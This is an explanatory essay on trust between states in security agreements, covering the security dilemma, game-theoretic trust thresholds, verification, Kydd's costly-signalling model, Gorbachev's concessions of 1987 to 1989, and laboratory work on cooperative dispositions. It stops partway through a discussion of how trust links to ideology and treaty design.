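# Trust and domestic politics in international security agreements, from the League of Nations to AI

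## What does it mean for one state to trust another?

In international security agreements, states promise to limit weapons, defend one another, or settle disputes without war. These agreements include arms control treaties, alliances, and the founding charters of the League of Nations and the United Nations. No higher authority can reliably compel states to keep such promises, so a government that signs an agreement has to judge whether the other parties will do their part and whether their domestic politics will let them continue. Much of the scholarship on that judgement is about trust.

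Trust is the belief that another party will return cooperation instead of exploiting it. Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, describes it as placing one's interests in another's hands in the belief that they will not be harmed. This belief comes in degrees. It differs from hope, which is only a wish, because it is about what the other side will do. A government can badly want a rival to disarm while thinking it unlikely, and disarming first because of that wish would be reckless.

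Trust is also different from shared interest. States that want to fight the same enemy may cooperate closely, but Rathbun points out that if their preferences are identical, none of them is giving something up now in return for something later, so the question of trust does not arise. Britain and France came close to this after the rise of Hitler. Each felt safer when the other bought more arms, so neither was relying on the other's restraint.

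Certainty leaves no room for trust either. *The Dark Matter of World Politics* (Ku and Mitzen 2022) borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that people use trust as a substitute for certainty they cannot get. A state would not need trust if inspectors could see every weapon and every plan and it had time to respond to whatever they found, but real inspections fall well short of that.

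Scholars divide trust by its source. Strategic trust is trust in a particular state, based on information about its interests and incentives. Generalized trust is a belief that others are mostly trustworthy, held before there is evidence about a particular partner. Rathbun argues that generalized trust had to exist before states could build organisations like the League.

Scholars disagree about whether a state can trust anyone at all. Ku and Mitzen describe one group that treats the state as if it were a person with beliefs, and another that thinks only leaders and negotiators can trust. On the second view, trust is fragile because a change of negotiator may change the outcome. The simplest solution is to read "Washington trusts Moscow" as shorthand for a belief among the people who decide American policy. Those people leave office, a problem this report returns to below.

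### The security dilemma and two games

Two governments can both want peace and still arm against each other. This problem is usually called the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts it with safety at home, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet large enough to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies.

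When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority could lead to the conquest of Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the Germans also knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet in any quarrel.

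The dilemma gets worse when governments do not notice it. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear the alliance. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. A government that reasons this way will take any objection from a rival as evidence that the rival is planning aggression. A government that knows about the security dilemma can also make the opposite mistake and believe it is in one when it is not. Jervis gives this mistake equal weight. British leaders made it in the 1930s when, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the previous war, they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

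Game theory helps describe what the government is unsure of. Suppose two states can each cooperate, say by disarming, or refuse. In an assurance game, each state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, but will cooperate only if it expects the other to do so. This game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag together, or any one of them can desert the others to chase a hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather exploit the other than cooperate with it. The numbers below are arbitrary measures of how much a state values each outcome.

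| Outcome for the state | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 3 | 4 |
| Both refuse | 2 | 2 |
| It cooperates and the other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the order of the top two values, but this changes what trust can do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by refusing whatever the other side does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if it does not. Full confidence in the partner only makes exploitation more attractive. Jervis notes that this no longer holds if the same players expect to meet repeatedly, since each then has future cooperation to lose. In the assurance game, the best choice depends on what the other side will do, so a change in expectations can change the result from an arms race to disarmament.

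A government normally knows its own preferences but has to guess at its partner's. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), a benign state has the preferences in the first column, a hostile one has those in the second, and trust is the probability that the partner is benign. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024) uses nearly the same set-up. It also warns that some authors apply the term "security dilemma" to games of the prisoner's dilemma type, which accounts for some of the confusion in the literature. Here the term means the case in which both states may prefer peace but neither can be sure that the other does.

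### How much trust is enough?

Take a state with the assurance preferences: 4 from mutual cooperation, 3 from exploiting the other, 2 from mutual refusal and 0 if the other exploits it. Let *p* be the chance, in its own estimate, that the other side will cooperate. Its expected payoffs are:

- if it cooperates: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- if it refuses: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Cooperation is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. So although this state prefers mutual cooperation to every other outcome, it should not cooperate with a partner it thinks is 60% likely to cooperate.

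Now add verification, the means by which parties check that others are complying with an agreement. Suppose that inspectors or satellites would give early warning of cheating, so that the state could begin to rearm before the damage was complete. Its worst payoff rises from 0 to 1, and nothing else changes:

- if it cooperates: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- if it refuses: 2 + *p*, as before

Cooperation is now better when 2*p* is greater than 1, so the threshold falls to 1/2. The partner at 60% is now an acceptable risk, but a partner at 40% is still not. Verification has reduced the trust the state needs, but the state still needs some. The threshold would reach zero only if the worst payoff rose to 2, meaning that the other side's cheating would leave the state no worse off than having no agreement.

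If exploitation would instead be a catastrophe, worth −10 rather than 0, the same calculation gives a threshold of 12/13, or about 92%. Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive being cheated find it easier to trust, because they can wait for clear evidence before they react. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take a lead. Supporters expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the weapon first. The two camps could therefore have disagreed about restraint even if they had agreed completely about Soviet intentions.

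A state can also improve its worst case by arming more heavily, but those arms may worsen its rival's worst case and so raise the rival's threshold. This is the security dilemma again, expressed in numbers. Monitoring on both sides can lower both thresholds at once.

So far *p* has been the chance that the partner will *cooperate*. This is lower than the chance that it is benign, because a benign partner has its own threshold and will refuse if it does not trust the first state enough. If there is an 80% chance that the partner is benign, and an 80% chance that a benign partner trusts enough to go ahead, the chance of cooperation is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, just short of 2/3. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, both parties choose conflict if either thinks it likely enough that the other is a bad type, even though both may prefer peace. The trusted state knows that its partner is afraid and expects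 it to act on that fear, so it protects itself.

These thresholds describe what a calculating government ought to do, but real people may behave differently. In laboratory experiments, Yoder and Haynes found that subjects cooperated significantly less often than the standard model predicts, and that low initial trust did more harm than predicted. This gives some support to offensive realists, who hold that states cannot know one another's intentions and must plan for the worst. But planning for the worst means treating *p* as zero whenever it is less than one. In the worked example, such a state would turn down a partner it thought 90% likely to cooperate, and would give up an expected payoff of 3.6 for one of 2.9.

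### What verification can and cannot settle

Early warning helps a state that fears exploitation, but it does less to restrain a partner that wants to exploit. Raising the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma column from 0 to 1 would still leave that state better off refusing in every case. To change its behaviour, verification has to reduce the gain from cheating, for example by letting the other side detect a violation and respond before the cheater benefits much. If that lowered the payoff from cheating from 4 to below 3, the hostile state would in practice have assurance preferences, whatever its leaders wanted.

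Jervis says that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a partner will not turn aggressive later and acquire the means to act on it. Inspection can, however, relieve immediate worries and give notice of coming dangers. He thinks that breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones helps in a similar way. A state cheated at the first of ten equal steps loses about a tenth of what it would have lost in a single exchange, and it can stop there. But a patient cheat can behave well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating, are meant to distinguish such a partner from an honest one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of reassurance around them.

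Inspection can also go wrong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of what the adversary has done. A third problem, misunderstanding, arises when a state does not know how the other side has read its past actions. They give the example of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a significant escalation. In their model of repeated encounters, private misperceptions can produce long conflicts between states that both prefer peace, even when errors are very rare. When both sides can see the faulty signal, cooperation eventually returns. This seems a good reason for an agreement to include a forum where an accused state can learn what the inspectors think they saw.

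### Two doubts about a partner

A state considering an agreement may doubt its partner's intentions. The partner may be planning to cheat, or may be signing to gain time. Most of the formal theory deals with this doubt. A state may also believe the present government completely but doubt whether the next one will honour the agreement, since new leaders come to power and values shift. Jervis lists this problem among the ways in which international politics is harder than the stag hunt: decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". This doubt about political durability remains even if today's leaders are sincere.

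The two doubts must be combined. Suppose a state puts the chance that the present government is sincere at 90%, and the chance that its successor will keep a sincerely made agreement at 70%. The chance that neither fails is then 63%. If either failure would leave the state with the worst payoff, this is below the 2/3 threshold, although most people would call each estimate fairly encouraging on its own. With the warning system in place, the threshold is 1/2, and 63% is above it.

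The failures need not be equally bad, however. A government that cheats in secret leaves its partner exposed, while one that withdraws openly after a period of notice may only return both sides to mutual refusal, which was worth 2 in the example. A notice period therefore limits the harm from withdrawal roughly as early warning limits the harm from cheating, provided that the other side can rebuild what it gave up before the period ends.

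Evidence about whether a state is complying now may be nearly useless for judging whether it will keep complying, and vice versa. An inspector who counts missiles, for example, learns very little about the next election. To judge whether a commitment will last, a partner has to look at domestic politics and at the commitment's legal form. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts that a treaty binds it. It usually follows some approval at home, and often comes well after a leader's signature. The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in the United States than in international law. It refers to an agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators voting consent. A vote of that size is some evidence that support reaches beyond one president and one party. A foreign government then has less reason to fear the next election, though it has no assurance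 about later ones.

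## How can a distrusted state show that it will keep its word?

A distrusted state gains little by promising to behave well. Promising requires no sacrifice, so a government that intends to cheat on an agreement will promise to keep it, just as one that intends to comply will. Reassurance, which means persuading another state that one's intentions are not aggressive, requires an action that a cheat would not want to copy.

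### What makes a signal believable

In this example, a state's partner cannot tell whether the state is trustworthy or an exploiter. The numbers are illustrative and are not Kydd's. Winning the partner's trust is worth 2 to a trustworthy state, which gets an agreement that works, and 3 to an exploiter, which gets the same agreement and a chance to gain by breaking it.

Suppose sending a signal lowers the state's payoff by 2.5, whichever type it is. A trustworthy state would end up 0.5 worse off by sending it and an exploiter 0.5 better off, so only the exploiter sends it. A partner who took the sacrifice as proof of good faith would trust only exploiters. Now suppose the signal lowers a trustworthy state's payoff by 1 and an exploiter's by 4. Overall, the trustworthy state would gain 1 by sending it and the exploiter would lose 1, so only the trustworthy state sends it.

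A large sacrifice therefore does not prove on its own that a state is trustworthy. An exploiter must lose more by making it than a trustworthy state would, and the difference must outweigh the exploiter's larger reward for deceiving. A cash gift does not work as a signal because both types lose the same amount. Scrapping the bridging equipment that an army needs for an invasion can work, because a state that is planning to invade loses the means to do so, while a state with no such plan loses only a little insurance.

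Quek notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) that most research on costly signals in international relations builds on two mechanisms. A state can sink a cost by accepting a loss now, whatever happens later, as when it scraps tanks. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a loss only if it goes back on its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

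Real signals rarely separate the two types perfectly. Suppose the partner starts with a trust of 0.4, and that every trustworthy state would send the signal but so would one exploiter in five, perhaps because some exploiters have less to lose. Out of 100 such states, 40 are trustworthy and all 40 signal. Of the 60 exploiters, 12 signal. A partner who sees the signal should therefore revise its trust to 40 out of 52:

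0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.77

This is above the 2/3 threshold from the previous section. But because a trustworthy state may still refuse out of fear, the partner also has to be at least 87% sure that the signaller trusts it in return. So both sides will usually need to reassure each other.

### Kydd's two rounds

Kydd's theory explains how there might be a signal that a trustworthy state would send but an untrustworthy one would not. In his model, two states interact over two rounds. Each is either trustworthy, with the preferences of the assurance game, or an exploiter, with those of the prisoner's dilemma, and knows only its own type. In round one, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each then sees the other's choice, revises its trust, and chooses again in round two. The payoffs have the same pattern in both rounds, but the stakes in round one can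 vary. For example, round one might involve withdrawing a few divisions, and round two a treaty covering whole armies.

This example uses the payoffs from the previous section, which again are not Kydd's numbers. The two types differ only in that a trustworthy state values mutual cooperation at 4 and exploiting the other at 3, while an exploiter values them at 3 and 4. Both sides start with a trust of 0.4, and *s* is the size of round one relative to round two, so *s* = 0.5 means that round one has half the stakes of round two.

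Suppose trustworthy states cooperate in round one and exploiters refuse. In round two, trustworthy states cooperate only if both sides cooperated in round one. This pattern can last only if neither type would gain by departing from it. The expected payoffs over both rounds are:

| Type of state | Cooperates in round one | Refuses in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 1.6*s* + 2.8 | 2.4*s* + 2 |
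| Exploiter | 1.2*s* + 2.8 | 2.8*s* + 2 |

The case of a trustworthy state that cooperates shows where these come from. In round one, it has a 40% chance that its partner cooperates, worth 4, and a 60% chance of being exploited, worth 0, for an expected payoff of 1.6*s*. In round two, it has a 40% chance of mutual cooperation and a 60% chance of mutual refusal, for an expected payoff of 2.8. If it had refused in round one, its partner would have taken it for an exploiter, and round two would have been worth only 2.

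Cooperating in round one raises the round-two payoff by 0.8 for both types, but it lowers the round-one payoff by 0.8*s* for the trustworthy state and by 1.6*s* for the exploiter. The trustworthy state will therefore cooperate in round one as long as *s* is no more than 1, while the exploiter will not if *s* is more than 0.5. When *s* is between 0.5 and 1, cooperation in round one identifies a trustworthy state.

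Kydd's central result generalizes this. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes explain why this condition should normally hold. Being exploited hurts both types equally, but only an untrustworthy state gives up a gain when it passes up a chance to exploit the other side. Here, too, the state that sends the signal risks a loss rather than accepting a certain one. If it cooperates early and the other side also cooperates, it is already better off.

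Outside the middle range, states learn less from the first round. If *s* is below 0.5, exploiters have a reason to bluff, cooperating on something minor so that they can cheat later on something important. If *s* is above 1, even trustworthy states are too afraid to go first. Two states that start with trust above the 2/3 threshold may also learn nothing from a small first round, because both types may cooperate in it. Trustworthy states would have cooperated in round two anyway, and exploiters are waiting until then to cheat.

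### Is there always a right-sized first step?

Offensive realists think the middle range hardly ever exists in practice. Yoder and Haynes call this objection a "Goldilocks problem". When states are insecure, a cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for a trustworthy state, but when exploitation is difficult, the gesture is so safe that exploiters will make it too. Kydd replies in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that trustworthy states can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" by starting with smaller gestures.

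The example bears him out, but with a catch. Repeating the calculation for other levels of starting trust gives these limits on the size of round one, as a percentage of round two:

| Starting trust | Smallest step that deters an exploiter | Largest step a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 11.8% |

There is always a gap between the two limits, as Kydd says, but at a trust level of 0.1 it is so narrow that a first step would fall within it mostly by luck. The two governments would also have to agree on how much that step was worth, and rivals often disagree about this. So Kydd's critics seem right that very deep mistrust can make reassurance impossible in practice, though he also seems right that it remains possible in principle.

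### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at an experimental economics laboratory at Purdue University. In each game, the computer paired two players at random and made each a trustworthy player or an exploiter. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. In round two, a trustworthy player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the other, $0.33 for mutual refusal and nothing if exploited. An exploiter earned $1 for exploiting the other and $0.67 for mutual cooperation, with the other amounts unchanged. The stakes in round one ranged from a fifth to twice those in round two. Between the rounds, players guessed the other's type for a $0.50 prize and said how sure they were.

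The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicts. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85% when it was worth twice the second. Players' trust also rose more after a cooperative move when more was at stake. But trustworthy players were less willing to cooperate at higher stakes, so pairs of them were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle.

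Pairs of trustworthy players still cooperated far less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and starting trust, it predicts that every such pair will cooperate in round two. Averaged over the levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate for any size of first-round stakes was just over 40%. With high starting trust, the highest rate was 54%. With low starting trust, between 60% and 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at the middling stakes that should have favored cooperation.

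Some of this caution cost players money. Trustworthy players refused to cooperate in round one 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more on average, given how other players behaved. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in round one earned an average of $0.91 and refusing earned $0.65.

It is hard to say how far this applies to governments. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials may reason better than students, which would make their shortfall smaller. But the students had the large advantage of knowing the exact odds that their partner was trustworthy. The experimenters also made conditions more favourable by adding two higher levels of trust, after cooperation in preliminary trials that used only low trust fell far below the prediction. The experiment therefore gives good support to Kydd's mechanism but rather poor support to the idea that it can overcome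 any amount of mistrust.

### Gorbachev's concessions, 1987 to 1989

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and faced Western governments that had little reason to believe him. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire," and many of his officials thought it had cheated on earlier arms agreements.

The first big concession was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev had dropped his demand that the United States first accept limits on missile defence. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side let the other's inspectors onto its territory. Kydd's book treats the treaty as the first important costly signal of the period.

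Gorbachev went further in a speech at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, announcing cuts that did not depend on Western concessions. The Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 men within two years, and six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. These divisions were part of the force that NATO feared would lead an attack on Western Europe. Losing them would have set back a government that was planning such an attack, or wanted to keep the threat of one, much more than a government that had no such plan and could use the savings. Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989, and later that year Moscow let Communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army.

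Western leaders changed their minds at different times. In May 1988, Reagan said in Red Square that his talk of an evil empire belonged to another era. But when George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, after the United Nations speech, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, was still saying publicly that the Cold War was not over. Bush spent months reviewing policy before he embraced Gorbachev's reforms. By the end of 1989, he was offering to lift trade restrictions and saying that he wanted the reforms to succeed.

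Sceptics reasonably argued that, with the Soviet economy in trouble, even an exploiter might cut its forces to gain a breathing space and rearm later. If most exploiters in that position would have made the same cuts, the cuts were weak evidence of trustworthiness. This explanation fits the troop reductions better than the events of late 1989, because a government that only wanted a pause would have been unlikely to give up its allies and the territory from which it could threaten the West. The sequence was more convincing than any one step because each step ruled out some of the exploiters that might have taken the earlier ones.

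Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, doubts that sacrifice explains why some signals succeed. He studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War, including troop cuts in 1956, 1960 and 1988. All three cuts involved sacrifice, but he judges that American officials misread the signal in 1956 and read it correctly in 1988. He thinks this is because officials look for signs that the other side's leaders are risking their own political positions, for instance by acting against the military's interests. Officials are less convinced by a leader who makes the population bear the burden and who would stay in power if the policy failed.

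This can fit Kydd's theory if what matters is what the leader himself stands to lose. But a leader who risks his position to prove that he is sincere may lose it, and his partner then has to worry about his successor. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and he was out of office by the end of that year. The West's main protection was that his concessions were hard to reverse. A successor could not have put destroyed missiles back into service or easily returned the divisions to Central Europe.

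### Reform at home as a signal

Reagan's remark in Red Square came six months before the troop cuts, so something else must have impressed him. Possibilities include the INF Treaty and what Gorbachev was doing inside the Soviet Union.

In December 1986, a year before the INF Treaty, Gorbachev let the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. He later allowed more open criticism of the state, some private enterprise, and much more Jewish emigration. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had made an impression on some of Gorbachev's severest critics.

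According to a recent argument, such choices can start a process of reassurance when arms control is still too risky. First, some domestic policies are more attractive to governments that also want cooperation abroad, so a government's choice of policy is evidence of its foreign intentions. Second, the benefit of a domestic policy depends less on what the rival does than the benefit of arms control. A state that cuts its missiles may be in danger if the other side does not follow. But the Soviet leadership expected more open discussion to expose corruption and waste at home, whatever the United States did. A trustworthy government that is too frightened to disarm may therefore still be willing to reform, and if a government refuses to reform, its rival can no longer attribute the refusal to fear of exploitation.

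Reform can raise trust even if the link between domestic and foreign intentions is not very strong. In another invented example, a rival's trust starts at 0.2. Eight in ten trustworthy governments would adopt a certain reform, and so would three in ten exploiters, for their own reasons. A rival who sees the reform should raise its trust to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.24), or 0.4. That is still below the threshold for cooperation, but in the table above, the same rise widened the range of useful first steps from 22–29% of the main stakes to 50–100%. Reform can therefore make it easier to choose a military signal of the right size, which would earlier have been almost impossible.

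A reform can reassure other states without being liberal. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials were unsure about its leader, Park Chung-hee, who had once had Communist ties. They wanted to know whether he would be a reliable partner against Communism, and his crackdown on Communists at home helped to reassure them.

It is hard to know which domestic policies go with which foreign ones. A state that plans to exploit others' cooperation could also want a more efficient economy, and might want it so that it can compete better later. The same Soviet leaders changed both domestic and foreign policy within a few years, so historians cannot measure the effect of each separately. The order of events still suggests that the domestic changes helped build trust, because they began before the largest military concessions.

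### The cost of strict reciprocity

A cautious government might simply cooperate when the other side cooperates and refuse when it refuses, without trying to infer what the other side wants. This strict reciprocity rewards good behaviour and limits losses, but *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) argues that it also makes trust harder to build. If cooperation reliably earns cooperation, hostile states have a strong reason to cooperate too, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of what they want. The paper illustrates its model with British foreign policy before the First World War.

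In the earlier example, trust rose from 0.4 to 0.77 when one exploiter in five sent the signal. If strict reciprocity led four exploiters in five to send it, trust would rise only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.48), or about 0.45. A less reciprocal policy would make the other side's cooperation more informative, but the government would lose short-term cooperation from hostile states.

The same reasoning applies to verification. If inspectors would catch any violation quickly, even an exploiter has good reason to comply, so ten years of compliance may show only that the inspections work. This is a problem only if one side takes the clean record as proof of good intentions and agrees to relax the inspections. To learn a partner's intentions, a government has to watch what the partner does when it has some real freedom to cheat, and must keep the stakes low enough to survive being cheated.

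### Do people read signals this way?

All these calculations assume that people who see the same signal agree on what it proves. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that people engage in motivated reasoning, accepting information that fits their general outlook and dismissing information that does not. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least. The signals therefore pushed opinion further apart, whereas the standard theory predicts that they would bring it together.

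A rationalist can reply that some of this could happen without any bias. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that a rival is trustworthy at 5%, while an optimist puts it at 50%. They agree that each signal is five times as likely to come from a trustworthy state as from an exploiter, and both update correctly:

| Signals seen | Sceptic's trust | Optimist's trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| One | 21% | 83% |
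| Two | 57% | 96% |
| Three | 87% | 99% |

After one signal the optimist has moved twice as far as the sceptic, and the gap between them has grown from 45 points to more than 60. It closes only after further signals. On this view, a single experiment may measure opinions while they are still diverging, and the remedy is to keep sending signals. The signals would have to be of different kinds, because an exploiter who can bluff once can often repeat the same bluff. American officials changed their minds slowly between 1987 and 1989, in a pattern that looks at least roughly like the sceptic's column.

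This reply does not fully answer the objection. People can reason well and still change their beliefs by different amounts, but inaccurate conclusions are harder to reconcile with good reasoning. Yoder and Haynes could check for accuracy because they knew every player's true type. They looked at trustworthy players in conditions where cooperating first was the rational choice. Those who cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 79% of the time, compared with 65% for those who refused. After seeing a partner cooperate, the refusers also raised their trust less, by an average of 0.189 compared with 0.254. Some people do seem to learn too little from good behaviour. If such people can veto an agreement, a signal that convinces everyone else may not be enough.

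People may also give more weight to alarming news than to reassuring news. This is sensible up to a point, because exploiters often have a reason to imitate friendly behaviour, whereas trustworthy states seldom have a reason to imitate hostile behaviour. In the first example every trustworthy state sent the signal, so a state that stayed silent had to be an exploiter, and trust should have fallen from 0.4 to zero. But that holds only if no trustworthy state is too frightened to signal. If half of them are, silence should lower trust only to about 0.29. An observer who still concludes that the silent state must be hostile makes the same mistake Senator Connally made about those who objected to NATO.

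## Do institutions create trust between states, or does trust come first?

Besides sending signals, states that distrust each other can build an institution, a lasting set of rules they agree to follow, often with an organisation to run it. Rational institutionalists think distrust is the main reason states build institutions. The political scientist Robert Keohane laid the foundation for this view in *After Hegemony* (1984).

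The argument starts with governments that would all gain from lasting cooperation, although each has a short-term reason to cheat and fears that the others will. As Rathbun summarizes it, an institution can make governments expect to keep dealing with each other, so that any that cheat risk losing future benefits. It can link issues, so that cheating on one agreement endangers others. It can also monitor what everyone does. Governments that distrusted each other at first can then see that their partners have a selfish reason to keep their word, so the institution creates strategic trust.

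None of this requires a government to think better of its partner's character. Inspectors can make an agreement acceptable just by reducing the trust it needs, as in the first section's worked example. Later scholars of "rational design", led by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, applied similar reasoning to the details of institutions. They expect states to give an institution more authority when distrust is worse.

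Rathbun argues that states need some trust in each other before they build an institution, because handing control to it exposes each state to the other members. He adds that if strong institutions were a response to distrust, members of the European Union should distrust each other more than other states do, and he thinks they distrust each other less.

The question is harder to answer for some institutions than for others. Two rivals can set up an inspection system before either scraps a missile, so they risk fairly little by starting. Promising to defend every other member of a pact against attack is riskier, because any help in return may come decades later, from governments that do not yet exist.

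### What multilateral promises ask of states

Promises of this kind are typical of multilateralism. Keohane defined multilateralism as coordinating policy among three or more states. Ruggie (1992), in *Multilateralism*, objected that this would include the trade system of Nazi Germany, in which Germany bargained separately with each partner over goods, quantities and prices. He defined it as coordinating relations among three or more states on the basis of general principles of conduct, which apply to a whole class of actions whatever the parties' particular interests or the circumstances of the case.

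Ruggie's main security example is collective security. In an ordinary alliance, state A promises to help B if C attacks it. In a collective security system, A also promises to help C if B attacks it, so A cannot know in advance whom it will have to fight.

Members of such a system have to rely on diffuse reciprocity, the expectation that benefits will roughly even out over time, because they cannot balance each exchange separately, as specific reciprocity requires. A member of a defence pact may wait a generation to find out whether the others will fight, whereas a government soon learns whether a trading partner pays. Rathbun argues that strategic trust cannot develop without a regular exchange to learn from.

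Meanwhile, the member's partners may abandon it when war comes, or entrap it in a war of their own making. They may spend too little on defence because they expect others to protect them, or use the organisation's procedures to meddle in the member's disputes. Rathbun thinks that only leaders with generalized trust will accept these risks. He notes that Keohane himself wrote in 1986 that diffuse reciprocity rests on confidence in the good faith of others.

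In Ruggie's account, by contrast, successful multilateral arrangements appear to lead their members to expect diffuse reciprocity. That may well explain why an organisation lasts, but a new one has no successes to show, so its founders need some other reason to join.

### Cooperators and competitors in the laboratory

Rathbun takes his evidence for generalized trust from social psychology. In a common type of experiment, a person first makes a series of choices about dividing points with a stranger. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describe a version with nine choices, each between three options like these:

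| Option | Points for the chooser | Points for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 500 | 500 |
| Individualist | 560 | 300 |
| Competitive | 490 | 90 |

The competitive option gives the chooser fewer points than either other option, but the largest lead over the stranger. Anyone who makes at least six choices of one kind counts as that type. The person then plays a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and predicts what the other player will do. Everyone faces the same payoffs and often knows nothing about the other player, so the situation cannot explain why some people expect more cooperation than others.

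Pletzer and colleagues combined the results of many such studies. Prosocial people expected more cooperation than individualists or competitors did, and those two groups did not differ significantly. These expectations partly explained why prosocial people cooperated more. Even individualists and competitors were more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to. This also helps Keohane's side, since it suggests that an institution can change selfish people's behaviour by making cooperation look more likely.

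The effect of disposition is modest. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found an average correlation of 0.30 between disposition and cooperation across 82 studies, so disposition accounts for about 9% of the variation in cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 when participants played for nothing and 0.23 when they played for money. If small payments weaken the influence of disposition, a decision about war might weaken it further, though no experiment can test this.

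In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (1970), Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski proposed an explanation for why people's expectations of others differ. They inferred from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that cooperators believe other people vary in how cooperative they are, whereas competitors believe everyone is competitive. Suppose a cooperator and a competitor each play several rounds with the same ten people, five of whom want to cooperate. The cooperator sees five people cooperate and five refuse. The competitor exploits the five willing partners, who then stop cooperating to protect themselves, so all ten end up looking competitive. The competitor has learned correctly how people treat a competitor, but very little about how they treat anyone else.

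This explanation may be wrong. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, noted that earlier tests had left some doubt about it. A rival explanation is that people assume others are like themselves, and Pletzer and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the two. Rathbun's argument depends more on expectations coming before behaviour. People might refuse to cooperate for some other reason and then excuse themselves by saying they expected the worst. If so, the link between expectations and behaviour should be stronger when experimenters ask about expectations after people have chosen whether to cooperate, but an analysis of 104 studies found no difference.

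A bigger gap between these experiments and generalized trust is that the sorting task measures what people *want* for themselves and others, whereas trust concerns what they *expect*. Rathbun, in *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012), treats the first as reducible to the second, arguing that trusting people see an assurance game in the same situation where others see a prisoner's dilemma. But expectations explained only part of the difference in cooperation that Pletzer and colleagues studied, so some of it probably comes from caring about the other player's payoff. Rathbun has stronger evidence from experiments that ask people before play how they expect others to behave. He reports that in these, trusting people cooperate more even in prisoner's dilemmas, while distrustful people often refuse even in assurance games. Trusting people are not especially gullible. They stop cooperating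 with partners who keep refusing, and they are better at judging what type of player they have met.

### From disposition to treaty design

Rathbun first connects trust with ideology to link individuals' attitudes to treaties. Several political psychologists argue that a sense of threat is central to right-wing views, and he cites a synthesis by John Jost and colleagues that covered 88 samples from many countries. He infers that people who expect others to do harm tend to favor strict law and order at home and a strong military abroad, while people who expect better of others tend to favor civil liberties and multilateral cooperation.

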